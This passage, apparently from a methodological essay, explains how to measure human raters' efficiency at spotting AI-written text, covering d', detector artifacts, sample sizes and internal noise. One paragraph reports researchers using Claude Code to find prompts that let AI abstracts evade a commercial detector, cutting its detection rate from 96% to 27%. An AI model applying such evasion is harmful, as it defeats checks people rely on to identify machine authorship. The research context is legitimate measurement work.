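A rater's estimated efficiency can depend heavily on the choice of classifier. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same 5,000 texts and reported AUROCs from 0.52, barely better than guessing, to 0.93. If a rater had a d' of 1 on these texts, converting the AUROCs to d' with the normal assumption would give an efficiency of 24% against the best detector and 86% against an old OpenAI detector built for GPT-2. The best detector was Creo and Ranganath's own, which they had trained on the same ten collections that supplied the test texts. This gave it an advantage over the other detectors, but a reference observer should have that advantage.

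Borrowing a classifier's score from another paper is also risky. Creo and Ranganath found four published AUROCs for a detector called Fast-DetectGPT: 0.99 from its inventors, and 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46 from others. An experimenter should instead run the reference observer on the outputs that the raters judged. Trying several classifiers makes sense, but the experimenter should choose among them on a separate set of texts, since the highest score on the test set may be partly luck. If the chosen classifier still improves with more training data, it is probably missing some of the evidence.

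### Evidence the rater never saw

A classifier can also score too high by using evidence that the rater couldn't see or that has nothing to do with authorship. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten widely used sets of scientific texts. They trained a simple classifier on 27 surface features, such as punctuation and line breaks, that don't reveal which words a text contains. On three sets of abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, the classifier scored between 0.95 and 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and beat every detector they tested.

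This happened because the human abstracts had kept the line breaks and double spaces of their source files, while the AI abstracts had come from the models as clean blocks of text. In one set, every human abstract contained a double space and only 2% of the AI abstracts did, so a search for double spaces was 99% accurate. Web browsers normally display two spaces as one, so a rater reading these abstracts on a web page could not see the difference. A rater with a d' of 1 has an efficiency of about 5% relative to the double-space rule, and about 18% relative to a word-based classifier that was 88% accurate on the same set.

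The remedy is to give every text the same spacing, quotation marks and dashes before training. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy did so, the surface classifier's score on that set fell from 0.997 to 0.73. To test existing detectors, they also added human-style line breaks to AI abstracts without changing any words. On the arXiv sets, this reversed 42% to 58% of one popular detector's correct decisions, beyond the effect of a placebo edit. On other sets, the surface classifier relied on word length. The experimenter should leave that difference in, because it is a real difference in style that raters could notice too.

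*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) similarly concludes that many detectors distinguish particular collections of text but don't reliably identify machine authorship. The features that worked best on familiar texts were also the most likely to fail on other texts.

Large language models raise a further problem as reference observers because they have broad background knowledge. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It correctly named the reviewer for 55% of them, with no web access and no list of candidates. A model that recognises the author of an essay has evidence that few raters have. Dates could also reveal the source, since a text from before 2022 is almost certainly human. Desai and colleagues changed all the years in 190 texts to 2026, and three leading models each changed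 at most four verdicts, no more than when they answered the same prompt again. Experimenters could test other suspected shortcuts in a similar way.

### New models and unfamiliar writing

A reference observer trained on the wrong texts performs poorly, which makes raters look better than they should by comparison. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on abstracts written by one open model, Llama 3.3, and found that it caught only 55% of those written by another, gpt-oss-120b. Commercial detectors can also miss text from unfamiliar models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram, a leading commercial detector, flagged only 34% of the abstracts that Ren and colleagues generated with it, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Pangram's makers reported at the time that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts. Ren and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suggested that text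 length or their prompts might be responsible. Pangram did much better on their abstracts after an update in May.

They also used Anthropic's Claude Code to search for instructions that would help AI abstracts evade detectors. Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% to 27%, but the abstracts still contained enough evidence for a detector that could also learn from an unlabelled mixture of the new texts to catch 93%. If Pangram had been used to approximate the ideal observer, a rater who caught 40% of the AI abstracts without misclassifying more human abstracts than Pangram did would have appeared to beat the ideal observer. A reference observer can legitimately learn from the mixture because the ideal observer already knows both distributions.

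Human writing changes as well. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on texts from 2010 and found that it recognised 86% of human sentences from that year but only 73% of those from 2020. They had to use old texts because nobody can be sure that a person wrote a recent text from the internet. For the same reason, it is getting harder to train a reference observer for today's writing.

Genre can matter even more. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an open version of Pangram with a threshold that should have flagged 1% of human texts. The detector flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages that the researchers took to be human, and 28.5% of bilingual ones. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), the false-alarm rate reached 17% on Wikipedia articles. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) found that detectors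 with near-perfect scores on familiar data often struggled with new prompts, models or datasets, and that no single linguistic feature explained every detector's failures.

In an early and notorious case described by Schnell, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers in 2023. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, but only 12% after ChatGPT had enriched their vocabulary. The detectors had apparently treated predictable wording as a sign of AI. Another team built detectors specifically for essays from a standardised graduate admissions test, and reported near-perfect results with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. Schnell explains that these were different statistical experiments, and I think an experimenter choosing a reference observer should copy the second team.

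### What detectors achieve on recent models

The most extensive current comparison is by Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram's maker. They took 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews, and asked language models who had written each one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the entirely AI-generated texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini flagged one as AI-generated and Pangram flagged none.

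The models might have been trained on these public datasets, so Desai and colleagues also tested them on 200 stories published after their training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On news articles published after the models' release, Gemini flagged as AI-written 0.5% of the ones Pangram classified as human-written, but nobody knows whether people actually wrote them.

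Smaller tests gave similar results. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-alarm rates for both detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose tenfold when the researchers counted its "mixed" verdicts as AI and accepted less confident verdicts. They could not measure hit rates because they did not know which of the later applicants had used AI.

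AI prose is harder to identify when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the text. Claude Fable 5.2 identified such prose as AI in 81% of cases, and the open models that Desai and colleagues tested did so in 51% to 62%. Labelling some of this prose as AI is debatable, though, because the lightest edits in one dataset changed only about 2% of the words.

Language models have only recently become accurate enough to use as reference observers. On a sample of 860 documents that included the mixed cases, GPT-4o (2024) correctly judged who wrote the prose 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75% of the time, and Fable 5.2 94% of the time. Using GPT-4o to approximate an ideal observer would have made most raters look close to perfect.

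### When the reference observer hardly ever errs

The d' of a near-perfect detector is hard to estimate because d' has no finite value when the detector makes no mistakes. If it makes no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts, its true error rates could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. We can only say that its d' is probably at least 4.3, so a rater with a d' of 1 has an efficiency of at most about 5%.

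A common workaround is to count half an error in each class when the detector made none. With 200 texts per class, that gives a d' of 5.6 and puts our rater's efficiency at 3.2%. With 2,000 per class and still no errors, d' rises to 7.0 and efficiency falls to 2.1%, although the rater and the evidence in each text are the same. It is therefore better to report an upper limit on efficiency than a precise figure.

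The assumption of normal curves also starts to matter a lot. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), written by the detector's maker, gives a false-alarm rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. The two error rates imply a d' of about 6.6, but the AUROC implies only 3.4. Unless the figures come from different sets of texts, normal curves of equal width don't describe this detector. A rater's efficiency would be nearly four times as high with the lower d' as with the higher one.

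The most practical remedy is to make the task harder for everyone by using shorter excerpts. In the marker-word example, the best judge of a 100-word excerpt is right only 63% of the time. Real sentences contain more evidence than that. When Ren and colleagues trained and tested detectors on the same model's output, accuracy on single sentences was almost always above 89%, which is high but still leaves enough errors to measure d'. Excerpts can be too short, though. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* found that linguistic features become unreliable in very short texts, so the classifier may miss evidence that is there.

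Another option is to shorten the text for the classifier alone until it is only as accurate as raters who read the whole essay. This resembles the laboratory method of adjusting an image's contrast. If raters need 800 words to reach an accuracy that the classifier reaches with 80, their efficiency is about 10%, provided that the evidence is spread evenly through the essay and each part adds something new. If later paragraphs mostly repeat the patterns of earlier ones, the classifier loses less by seeing only a short excerpt, and the calculation underestimates raters' efficiency.

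Efficiency on excerpts may also differ from efficiency on whole essays, just as Y.G.'s efficiency with scatterplots fell as the sets grew. Raters might use most of the evidence in a sentence but very little of the evidence in a long essay. An experimenter who cares about whole essays should therefore measure efficiency at several lengths.

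## Measuring raters and calculating their efficiency

Once the experimenter has a reference observer, the rest of the study goes in this order:

1. Choose texts that are neither too easy nor too hard, for the raters or for the reference observer.
2. Give each rater a random selection in random order.
3. Ask for a definite answer on every text, plus a confidence rating.
4. Calculate d' for the raters and for the reference observer on the same texts.
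5. Divide the rater's d' by the reference observer's and square the result.
6. Repeat the calculation on resampled texts and raters to see how far the figure could be off.

### Choosing texts and collecting judgments

A test can't measure skill if everyone passes it or everyone guesses. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial proficiency test on which professional fingerprint examiners did exceptionally well, but people with no experience of fingerprints could also solve many of its cases. *The Association Between the Processing of Binaural Temporal-Fine-Structure Information and Audiometric Threshold*, a meta-analysis of hearing tests, warns that a d' above about 3 is very hard to measure in practice. A d' of 3 corresponds to 93% accuracy, so if a reference observer does better than that, the test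 needs the shorter excerpts already suggested for near-perfect detectors.

The experimenter can use a pilot on separate texts to choose the text length. In laboratories, software can adjust the signal during the test. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) describes methods that estimate the signal intensity at which an observer's d' is 1. The experimenter must not discard individual texts because they are easy for the classifier, since that would lower the classifier's d' and raise every rater's efficiency even if the raters read no better.

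Randomly selecting test cases matters more than one might expect, because a few easy cases can make people appear to improve. Robson and colleagues simulated a training course that taught people nothing, with a test of 24 fingerprint comparisons before and after it. When the second test included three easy comparisons, more than half of the simulated studies found a significant improvement. With four easy ones, the test needed up to 96 comparisons before d' stopped showing a false improvement most of the time. Drawing a fresh random selection for each rater from a large pool fixes this. In their own experiment, they also gave each expert and a matched novice the same selection, so that neither group could get easier cases than the other.

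The experimenter should tell raters how common each class is, as Abbey and Eckstein did with their blurred bumps. They also told observers after every trial whether they had been right, which makes sense for measuring how well people can do with practice. Robson and colleagues gave no feedback, which is closer to ordinary rating, where raters rarely learn the answer.

Raters should not be able to choose "not sure" instead of giving an answer. Robson and colleagues describe a handwriting study in which professional examiners were right on 73% of the samples and said "inconclusive" on 23%, while novices were right on 80% and said "inconclusive" on 8%. The novices score higher if inconclusive answers count as wrong, the professionals score higher (95% to 87%) if those answers are left out, and the two groups are nearly level if each inconclusive answer gets half a point. Robson and colleagues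 suggest asking for a forced choice and asking separately whether the evidence was sufficient.

### From answers to d'

With the hits and false alarms in hand, d' takes one subtraction. In the fingerprint experiment, 44 experts and 44 novices each judged 24 difficult pairs of prints. Experts correctly said "same" for 77% of the matching pairs and novices for 70%, which looks like a small difference. But experts also said "same" for 12% of the pairs that didn't match, and novices for 52%. Those counts give a d' of about 1.92 for the experts and 0.48 for the novices. Squaring the ratio, the novices used about 6% as much of the evidence as the experts did, whatever an ideal observer could have achieved. (This is a calculation from the pooled counts; Robson and colleagues don't report efficiencies.)

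Many studies of raters publish only an accuracy, p. If the rater judges one text at a time and has no leaning to either answer, the criterion lies halfway between the two distributions, at a distance of d'/2 from each centre. Then

d' = 2 × z(p)

In a two-alternative forced choice, the rater compares two texts. The difference between their amounts of evidence averages d', but both amounts vary, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 and not 1. Then

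d' = √2 × z(p)

| Accuracy | d' if the rater judged single texts | d' if the rater judged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 1.81 |

Pairs are easier than single texts, so a judge with a d' of 1 gets 76% of pairs right and 69% of single texts. The formula for pairs also converts a detector's AUROC to d', because AUROC is the accuracy the detector would have on pairs.

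Using the wrong formula for d' can cause a large error in efficiency, because efficiency depends on the square of d'. Suppose raters judged pairs, but the experimenter converts their accuracy with the formula for single texts. If the reference observer's d' is correct, the raters' efficiency comes out twice as high as it should. The opposite mistake halves it. If the raters and the reference observer did the same task and the experimenter uses the same wrong formula for both, the error cancels. Some researchers also use "two-alternative forced choice" to mean one item with two possible answers, so it's worth checking whether the raters saw one item or two.

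Even a published d' may need converting. *Omit needless words*, a study of how people judge the length of sentences, sets the standard deviation at 0.5, so an unbiased rater who is 75% correct has a d' of 0.67, half the usual value. Comparing that with a conventional d' for the reference observer would give a quarter of the true efficiency, because efficiency is the square of the ratio between the two.

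Both formulas also assume that the rater has no bias. The invented rater who said "AI" almost every time had a d' of 1 but only 57% accuracy. Calculating d' from that accuracy gives 0.35, and an efficiency about an eighth of the true figure. With pairs, raters may prefer the first or the left-hand text, so the experimenter should randomise the positions and count the two kinds of error separately.

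### A rater who notices a third of the markers

In the marker-word example, a 2,000-word essay contains an average of 4 marker words if a person wrote it and 12 if a model did, and the ideal observer is right 93% of the time. A rater who notices each marker with a probability of one third, independently of the others, sees an average of 1.33 markers in human essays and 4 in AI essays. This rater makes the best use of the markers noticed by answering "AI" when there are at least three.

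The rater then catches 76% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 15% of the human ones, for an accuracy of about 81%. This gives a d' of 1.75, against 2.98 for the ideal observer, so

efficiency = (1.75 ÷ 2.98)² ≈ 34%

This is close to the third of the markers that the rater noticed.

It isn't exactly a third because marker counts don't follow normal curves of equal width. The counts vary more in AI essays than in human ones. As a result, d' changes somewhat with the criterion, which it isn't supposed to do:

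| Markers the rater must see to answer "AI" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 74% | 1.46 | 24% |
| 3 | 76% | 15% | 1.75 | 34% |
| 5 | 37% | 1% | 1.94 | 42% |

The rater notices the same markers in every row. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a reanalysis of studies in which people judged whether arguments were valid, describes the same distortion. When the class to be detected has the wider distribution, d' is too high for strict judges and too low for lenient ones.

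This is what the confidence ratings are for. Suppose raters answer on a scale from 1 ("surely human") to 6 ("surely AI"). The experimenter can count only a 6 as "AI", then a 5 or a 6, and so on, and get five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from the same judgments. Together they trace out how hits and false alarms trade off, and reveal whether the two distributions are equally wide. If they aren't, a related measure takes the place of d':

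dₐ = √2 × (distance between the centres) ÷ √(sum of the two variances)

When the widths are equal, this measure is the same as d'. For the marker counts, it is 1.63 for the rater and 2.83 for the ideal observer, which gives an efficiency of exactly one third. If the experimenter asked for a yes-or-no answer and a separate confidence rating, we can merge the two. *Visual processing* combined them into one eight-point scale.

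### How far off the figure could be

If the marker rater judges 200 essays of each class and we know the ideal observer's d' exactly, the 95% interval for efficiency runs from roughly 24% to 47%. With 50 essays of each class, it would run from 16% to 60%, which is too wide to be of much use. With 800, it would run from 29% to 40%. If we also had to estimate the ideal observer's d' from 200 essays per class, the 200-essay interval would widen to about 23% to 52%, assuming the ideal observer's errors were independent of the rater's.

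A weak rater must judge far more texts than a strong one to show that they do better than guessing. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) calculates that comparing two AI models takes about 2.63 ÷ δ² judgments, where δ is the distance of the true preference from 50%. That many judgments gives a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. If users prefer one model 56% of the time, the comparison takes 731 judgments, more than most pairs of models get on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between chatbots. By the same formula, a rater whose true accuracy is 52% would have to judge about 6,600 texts to have a 90% chance of showing that they do better than guessing.

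In a real study, the simplest way to get a confidence interval is the bootstrap. The computer randomly redraws the study's texts and raters, allowing repeats, then recalculates both d' values and the efficiency. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because the rater and the reference observer are scored on the same redrawn texts each time, the interval accounts for any tendency for the same texts to be difficult for both.

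People leave out the step of redrawing the raters. A suspicious rater is suspicious of every text, so 100 judgments from one person carry less information about raters in general than 100 judgments from 100 people. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. From these ratings they simulated two AI models, one that answered as people do and another with 30% of its answers randomly altered, and tested whether the first was better.

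With 5,000 ratings, the test on accuracy gave a p-value of 0.019 when raters were drawn afresh for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one. The p-value rose to 0.045, only just significant, when the analysis accounted for who had rated what. On a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500. Experimenters can make this correction only if they record which rater gave which answer.

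### Raters who differ, perfect scores and lapses

Raters also differ in skill, and different ways of averaging them give different results. For example, if two unbiased raters have d' values of 0.5 and 2.5 and the ideal observer has a d' of 3, their efficiencies are 3% and 69%, which average 36%. Averaging the d' values before computing efficiency gives 25%, and pooling all their answers as though one person had given them gives 20%. The 36% figure is the average share of the evidence that the raters use, and is usually the one to report, preferably with the individual efficiencies beside it.

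Pooling is even worse when raters differ in bias. Suppose two raters both have a d' of 2, but one calls 98% of AI essays and 50% of human essays "AI", while the other calls 50% of AI essays and 2% of human essays "AI". Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d' of only 1.28, so pooling lowers their measured efficiency by nearly 60%.

Calculating d' for each rater avoids this but needs enough texts per rater. Efficiency depends on the square of d', so chance errors in either direction produce positive efficiency. Raters who guess blindly on ten texts of each class would average an efficiency of about 3% against the same ideal observer. When many people each judge only a few items, it helps to use a hierarchical model, which estimates each person's d' together with the spread of d' across people and gives less weight to uncertain individual results. *Assessing cognitive dysfunction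 in Parkinson's disease* reports using one because its online vision test could not include many trials per participant.

Small numbers of texts also produce perfect scores, for which d' is infinite. Researchers correct these scores by counting half an error or by using the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items in each class. In *Evaluation of a Frequency-Lowering Algorithm for Adults With High-Frequency Hearing Loss*, for example, 24 hits out of 24 become 24.5 out of 25. Any such correction limits how high d' can go, and in *Testing multi-scale processing in the auditory system* the limit was 4.48.

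The ceiling effect lowers the better judge's measured d' the most. Suppose a rater gets 10 of 12 texts right in each class and the reference observer gets all 24 right. After the log-linear correction, the rater's d' falls from 1.93 to 1.74, and the reference observer's becomes 3.54. The efficiency is then 24%. But if the reference observer's true d' is 5, the efficiency is really about 15%. Since a classifier takes little compute to run, the experimenter should test it on the whole pool of texts, not just the 24 that one rater saw.

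Inattention also lowers a rater's efficiency. If the marker rater guesses on one essay in ten, out of boredom or fatigue, the hit rate falls to 74%, the false-alarm rate rises to 19%, and efficiency drops from 34% to 26%. The experimenter can estimate the guessing rate by mixing in a few texts that no attentive reader could get wrong. A rater who misses 5% of these is probably guessing on about 10% of all the texts. *Generalization Mediates Sensitivity to Complex Odor Features in the Honeybee* describes a similar correction for inattentive bees.

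Whether to correct for lapses depends on the purpose. A company that relies on the ratings should leave the guesses in, because they affect the ratings it uses, while someone studying what people can pick up from a text would take them out. Either way, it helps to calculate efficiency separately for each session, as Abbey and Eckstein did, because a steady decline suggests fatigue.

### More texts or more raters

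With a fixed number of judgments, an experimenter can have one rater judge each of many texts or many raters judge each of fewer texts. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for comparisons between AI models. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings, including ratings of toxic comments, chatbot conversations and tweets about jobs. They tried totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and looked for the smallest total needed to reliably tell a good model from a slightly worse one.

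The best split between items and raters depended on the measure. Scoring models by agreement with the majority vote worked best with one or two raters per item on four of the five datasets, and the comparison needed between 250 and 2,500 ratings in total. Comparing the whole spread of people's answers to each item worked best with between 40 and 240 raters per item, and 250 to 1,000 ratings were enough. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend adding items to measure accuracy and adding raters to capture the range of opinion. They also say that the customary one to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten are often necessary, which fits capturing the range of opinion much better than measuring accuracy.

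Even the advice on accuracy looks less secure after the follow-up study that tracked individual raters. For the chatbot conversations, *Forest vs Tree* found that 1,000 ratings were enough to compare accuracies, with one rater per conversation. The follow-up resampled real ratings without assuming a particular distribution and found that 5,000 ratings were needed, with 40 raters per conversation. For the toxic comments, one rater per item remained the best choice. Neither study collected new ratings to test its recommendations.

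Efficiency studies have an advantage over these simulations because the experimenter already knows who wrote each text. The simulations treat the raters' answers as correct, so extra raters make the answer key more reliable. An efficiency study uses extra raters only to measure how much raters vary.

On a fixed budget, dividing the judgments among more raters can give a more precise estimate of the average d'. Suppose the raters' true d' values average about 1.75 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and there is money for 4,000 judgments. With ten raters judging 400 texts each, the estimated average would be accurate to within about 0.32. With forty raters judging 100 each, it would be accurate to within about 0.18, although each individual's d' would be much less certain. This assumes that every rater gets different texts. If all forty judge the same 100, the peculiarities of those texts affect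 everyone's score, and adding raters won't average them out.

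## Separating inconsistent judgment from badly weighted evidence

Suppose two raters both have an efficiency of 40%. One considers nearly all the cues in an essay but would often judge it differently a week later. The other is more consistent but ignores half of the cues. Combining several readings of each essay by the same rater would help the first rater a lot and the second very little. We can't tell these raters apart from their efficiency alone, so we need to split the loss of efficiency into a part due to inconsistent judgment and a part due to badly weighted evidence.

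### A formula for the two losses

Suppose a rater multiplies each cue by a weight, adds up the results and answers "AI" when the sum exceeds a criterion. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, worked out the efficiency of such a rater for signals hidden in noisy images. The same steps apply to essays if we keep the usual assumption of normal distributions with equal variance.

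Before internal noise is included, the rater's d' is r times the ideal d', where r is the correlation between the rater's weighted sum and the ideal observer's among essays of the same class. If both sums are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the rater's sum equals r times the ideal sum plus a remainder unrelated to it. The ideal sum already contains all the evidence about who wrote the essay, so the remainder has the same average for human and AI essays. Only the first part separates the two classes, and it does so by r times the ideal d'.

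Now add the internal noise. Let a be its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation that the essays themselves cause in the rater's sum. The noise leaves the distance between the classes unchanged but raises the variance from 1 to 1 + a², so

d' of the rater = r × d' of the ideal observer ÷ √(1 + a²)

and, dividing by the ideal d' and squaring,

efficiency = r² ÷ (1 + a²)

Here r² is the share of the evidence that the rater would use if they applied their weights with perfect consistency. Perception researchers call it sampling efficiency. Dividing it by 1 + a² accounts for the loss from internal noise. Ahumada points out that it doesn't matter whether the sum or the criterion varies, so a rater who is more suspicious on some days than on others also has internal noise.

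The earlier example has ten independent cues, each with a d' of 0.5. The wavering rater uses eight of them with equal weights, and the narrow rater uses five.

| | Wavering rater | Narrow rater |
|---|---|---|
| r² | 80% | 50% |
| a | 1 | 0.5 |
| Efficiency | 80% ÷ 2 = 40% | 50% ÷ 1.25 = 40% |
| Accuracy | 69% | 69% |
| Same answer on a second reading | 71% | 82% |

Both evaluators have a d' of 1, so an ordinary accuracy test would rate them equal. Only their test-retest agreement, shown in the last row, distinguishes them.

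### Showing the same items twice

Perception researchers measure internal noise with the double-pass method, which dates from 1964. In 1988 Burgess and Colborne showed how to calculate *a* from its results. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* (Murray, Patel and Yee, 2015) describes the procedure. The observer judges a series of stimuli, then judges the same stimuli again without knowing that they are repeats. The experimenter records the share of correct answers and the share of items that got the same answer both times.

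For any assumed d' and a, the model predicts accuracy and agreement. An essay with a given amount of evidence gets the answer "AI" with some probability p, because noise sometimes pushes the sum over the criterion. The probability of the same answer twice is p² + (1 − p)², and averaging this over all essays gives the predicted agreement. A computer then searches for the d' and a whose predictions come closest to the observed accuracy and agreement.

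We need the accuracy as well as the agreement because two raters can repeat their own answers equally often for different reasons. The narrow rater, who is right 69% of the time, gives the same answer twice on 82% of essays. A rater who is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes fall on essays at random each time, also gives the same answer twice on 82% of essays (90% × 90% + 10% × 10%). For this second rater, a is infinite because the differences between essays of the same class don't affect the answers.

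Essays are harder to repeat than patches of visual noise because people remember essays more easily. A rater who recognises an essay and recalls their earlier answer will look more consistent than they are. Leaving days or weeks between the readings, with many other essays in between, helps prevent this. With 100 repeated essays, an agreement of 71% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, which is barely precise enough to distinguish the wavering rater from the narrow one. With 400, the uncertainty falls to about 4 points.

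Neri (2018) explains in *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* that the method treats all internal noise as if it entered just before the decision, and that the simple version assumes the observer doesn't favour either answer. When Neri used a version that allows for such a bias, its estimates correlated at about 0.8 with those from the simple version. Neri also treats estimates of *a* below 0.2 or above 5 as implausible.

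Inconsistency may also come from probability matching. Someone who thinks an essay is 70% likely to be by a model might answer "AI" 70% of the time, when always answering "AI" would be right more often. Murray and colleagues tested for this using black and white blobs in visual noise, and found that practised observers were more consistent than probability matching predicts. The results for 22 inexperienced observers were less decisive, and most raters of AI outputs are closer to that group. A rater who matches probabilities would get a high value of a, but telling them always to pick the likelier answer might be enough to correct this.

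### How noisy people usually are

*How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* (Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri, 2012) collects earlier estimates of *a* and adds one for reading single words. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Task | a | Evidence left after noise, 1 ÷ (1 + a²) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether letters form a word | about 0.6 | 74% |
| Burgess and Colborne's experiments | 0.75 | 64% |
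| Simple perceptual tasks | 0.8 | 61% |
| Average over many perceptual tasks | 1.35 | 35% |

The word task is the closest to judging prose. Thirty-nine people decided whether strings of letters were Dutch words, and judged the same block of 500 strings twice, in most cases several weeks apart. They gave the same answer both times for 83% of the strings. Agreement was 90% for non-words and 76% for words, and for the rarest words it fell almost to the 50% expected from random answers. The noise estimate of 0.6 is probably low because the project kept only accurate participants, and the most accurate of them had the least noise.

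Murray and colleagues give 0 to 2 as the usual range for a, which limits how much inefficiency noise can explain. A rater with a d' of 1, compared with a near-perfect detector, has an efficiency of at most about 5%. Even if a were 2, noise alone would reduce efficiency only to 20%, so r² could be no higher than 25%. Such a rater must be missing or misweighting most of the evidence, unless raters of prose are much noisier than people in perception experiments.

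### Estimating cue weights

The quicker of two ways to find r is to rearrange the formula as r² = efficiency × (1 + a²) and use the value of a from the double-pass method. The resulting r measures how good the weights are, but we can't recover the weights themselves from it.

The longer method uses regression. The experimenter measures the cues in every essay, such as length, number of headings and typing errors, and puts them on a common scale. A logistic regression then predicts the rater's answers from the cues, and its coefficients are the rater's cue weights. A second regression predicts the ground truth from the same cues and gives the best weights. The experimenter then calculates both weighted sums for every essay and correlates them within each class to get r.

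If raters gave confidence ratings, an ordinal regression can use those instead of yes-or-no answers. *Forgetting in visual working memory* (Kuuramo, Saarinen and Kurki, 2022) did this with a four-step scale from "definitely similar" to "definitely different".

The method comes from two earlier ones. In the 1960s, Ahumada studied how people hear a tone in noise by recording the noise from each trial and checking which of its features went with which responses. The visual version, the classification image, came in 1996. The experimenter adds random noise to every picture, averages the noise separately for each of the two answers, and subtracts one average from the other to get a map of the weights the observer gave to different parts of the picture. In one early experiment, Ahumada judged whether the right half of a line was level with the left half or one pixel higher. The left half never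 moved, so an ideal observer would ignore it. The map showed that Ahumada had compared the two halves, presumably because of uncertainty about exactly where the line was.

The other ancestor is psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people see a hidden fact only through imperfect cues. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (2026) gives the standard version, which uses two regressions on the same cues, one for the fact and one for the person's judgment of it. The lens model equation then breaks accuracy down into how well the cues predict the fact, how closely the person's weights match the best ones, and how consistently the person applies them, plus a term for whatever the two regressions miss. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, recommend it for helping doctors and teachers judge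 better. The match between weights corresponds closely to r, and consistency corresponds to a, although a linear regression will also make a judge who follows a steady but complicated rule look inconsistent.

### When the weights mislead

In a laboratory, the experimenter makes the noise and can keep its parts independent, but the cues in essays are often correlated. Suppose raters respond only to length, and length correlates at 0.8 with the number of headings. If the experimenter measures headings but not length, headings will appear to influence the ratings strongly, even though removing them would not change the ratings.

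Including both cues removes that error but makes the weights harder to estimate. If the cues have a correlation of 0.8, estimating each weight as precisely as with unrelated cues takes about 2.8 times as many judgments. At 0.9, it takes about 5.3 times as many. Abbey and Eckstein faced a similar problem in their textured images, where neighbouring pixels vary together. They knew the texture exactly, so they could remove the correlations mathematically before averaging. For essays, a better solution is to change only one cue, for example by giving raters the same answer with and without headings.

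Random errors in the estimated weights also make r too low, because an imprecise set of weights correlates less well with the ideal set. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* warns that such errors can substantially affect sampling efficiency. An experimenter with few judgments and many cues may conclude that the rater weighs evidence badly when the low r comes from imprecise regression estimates.

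Murray, Bennett and Sekuler (2005), in *Classification images predict absolute efficiency*, showed that if an observer adds up weighted evidence and has some noise, the classification image predicts the observer's efficiency. We can therefore check whether a rater's weights and noise together predict the efficiency we measured directly. If the rater does much better than predicted, the list of cues is probably missing something the rater uses, or the rater combines cues in a way that a sum can't describe.

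Even in very simple tasks, people can combine evidence in ways that no single weighted sum describes. *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* (Neri, 2015) had ten people look for a faint striped patch hidden in four kinds of visual noise. A weighted sum described their answers well for each kind of noise taken separately, but no single weighted sum could account for all four. Someone reading an essay may likewise forgive a typing error in a chatty paragraph but treat it as significant in a formal one, and a single cue weight for typing errors would average over both cases.

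### How well anyone could predict a rater

Researchers often train a model to predict raters' choices and then measure how close it comes to perfect accuracy. It can't reach 100%, because raters don't always make the same choice when they judge the same outputs again. We can roughly estimate this ceiling from test-retest agreement, without ground truth.

Suppose a rater faces two options and, each time they see a particular item, picks option A with probability p. The chance of the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)². The best possible predictor names the more likely choice, so it is right with probability m, the larger of p and 1 − p. If every item is equally uncertain, the agreement x equals m² + (1 − m)², and solving for m gives

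m = (1 + √(2x − 1)) ÷ 2

At the other extreme, the rater is certain about some items and tosses a coin on the rest. The best predictor is then right on all of the certain items and half of the others. The rater's agreement is the same, so m = x. Any other mixture of items falls between these two cases, because the curve for m bulges above the straight line m = x.

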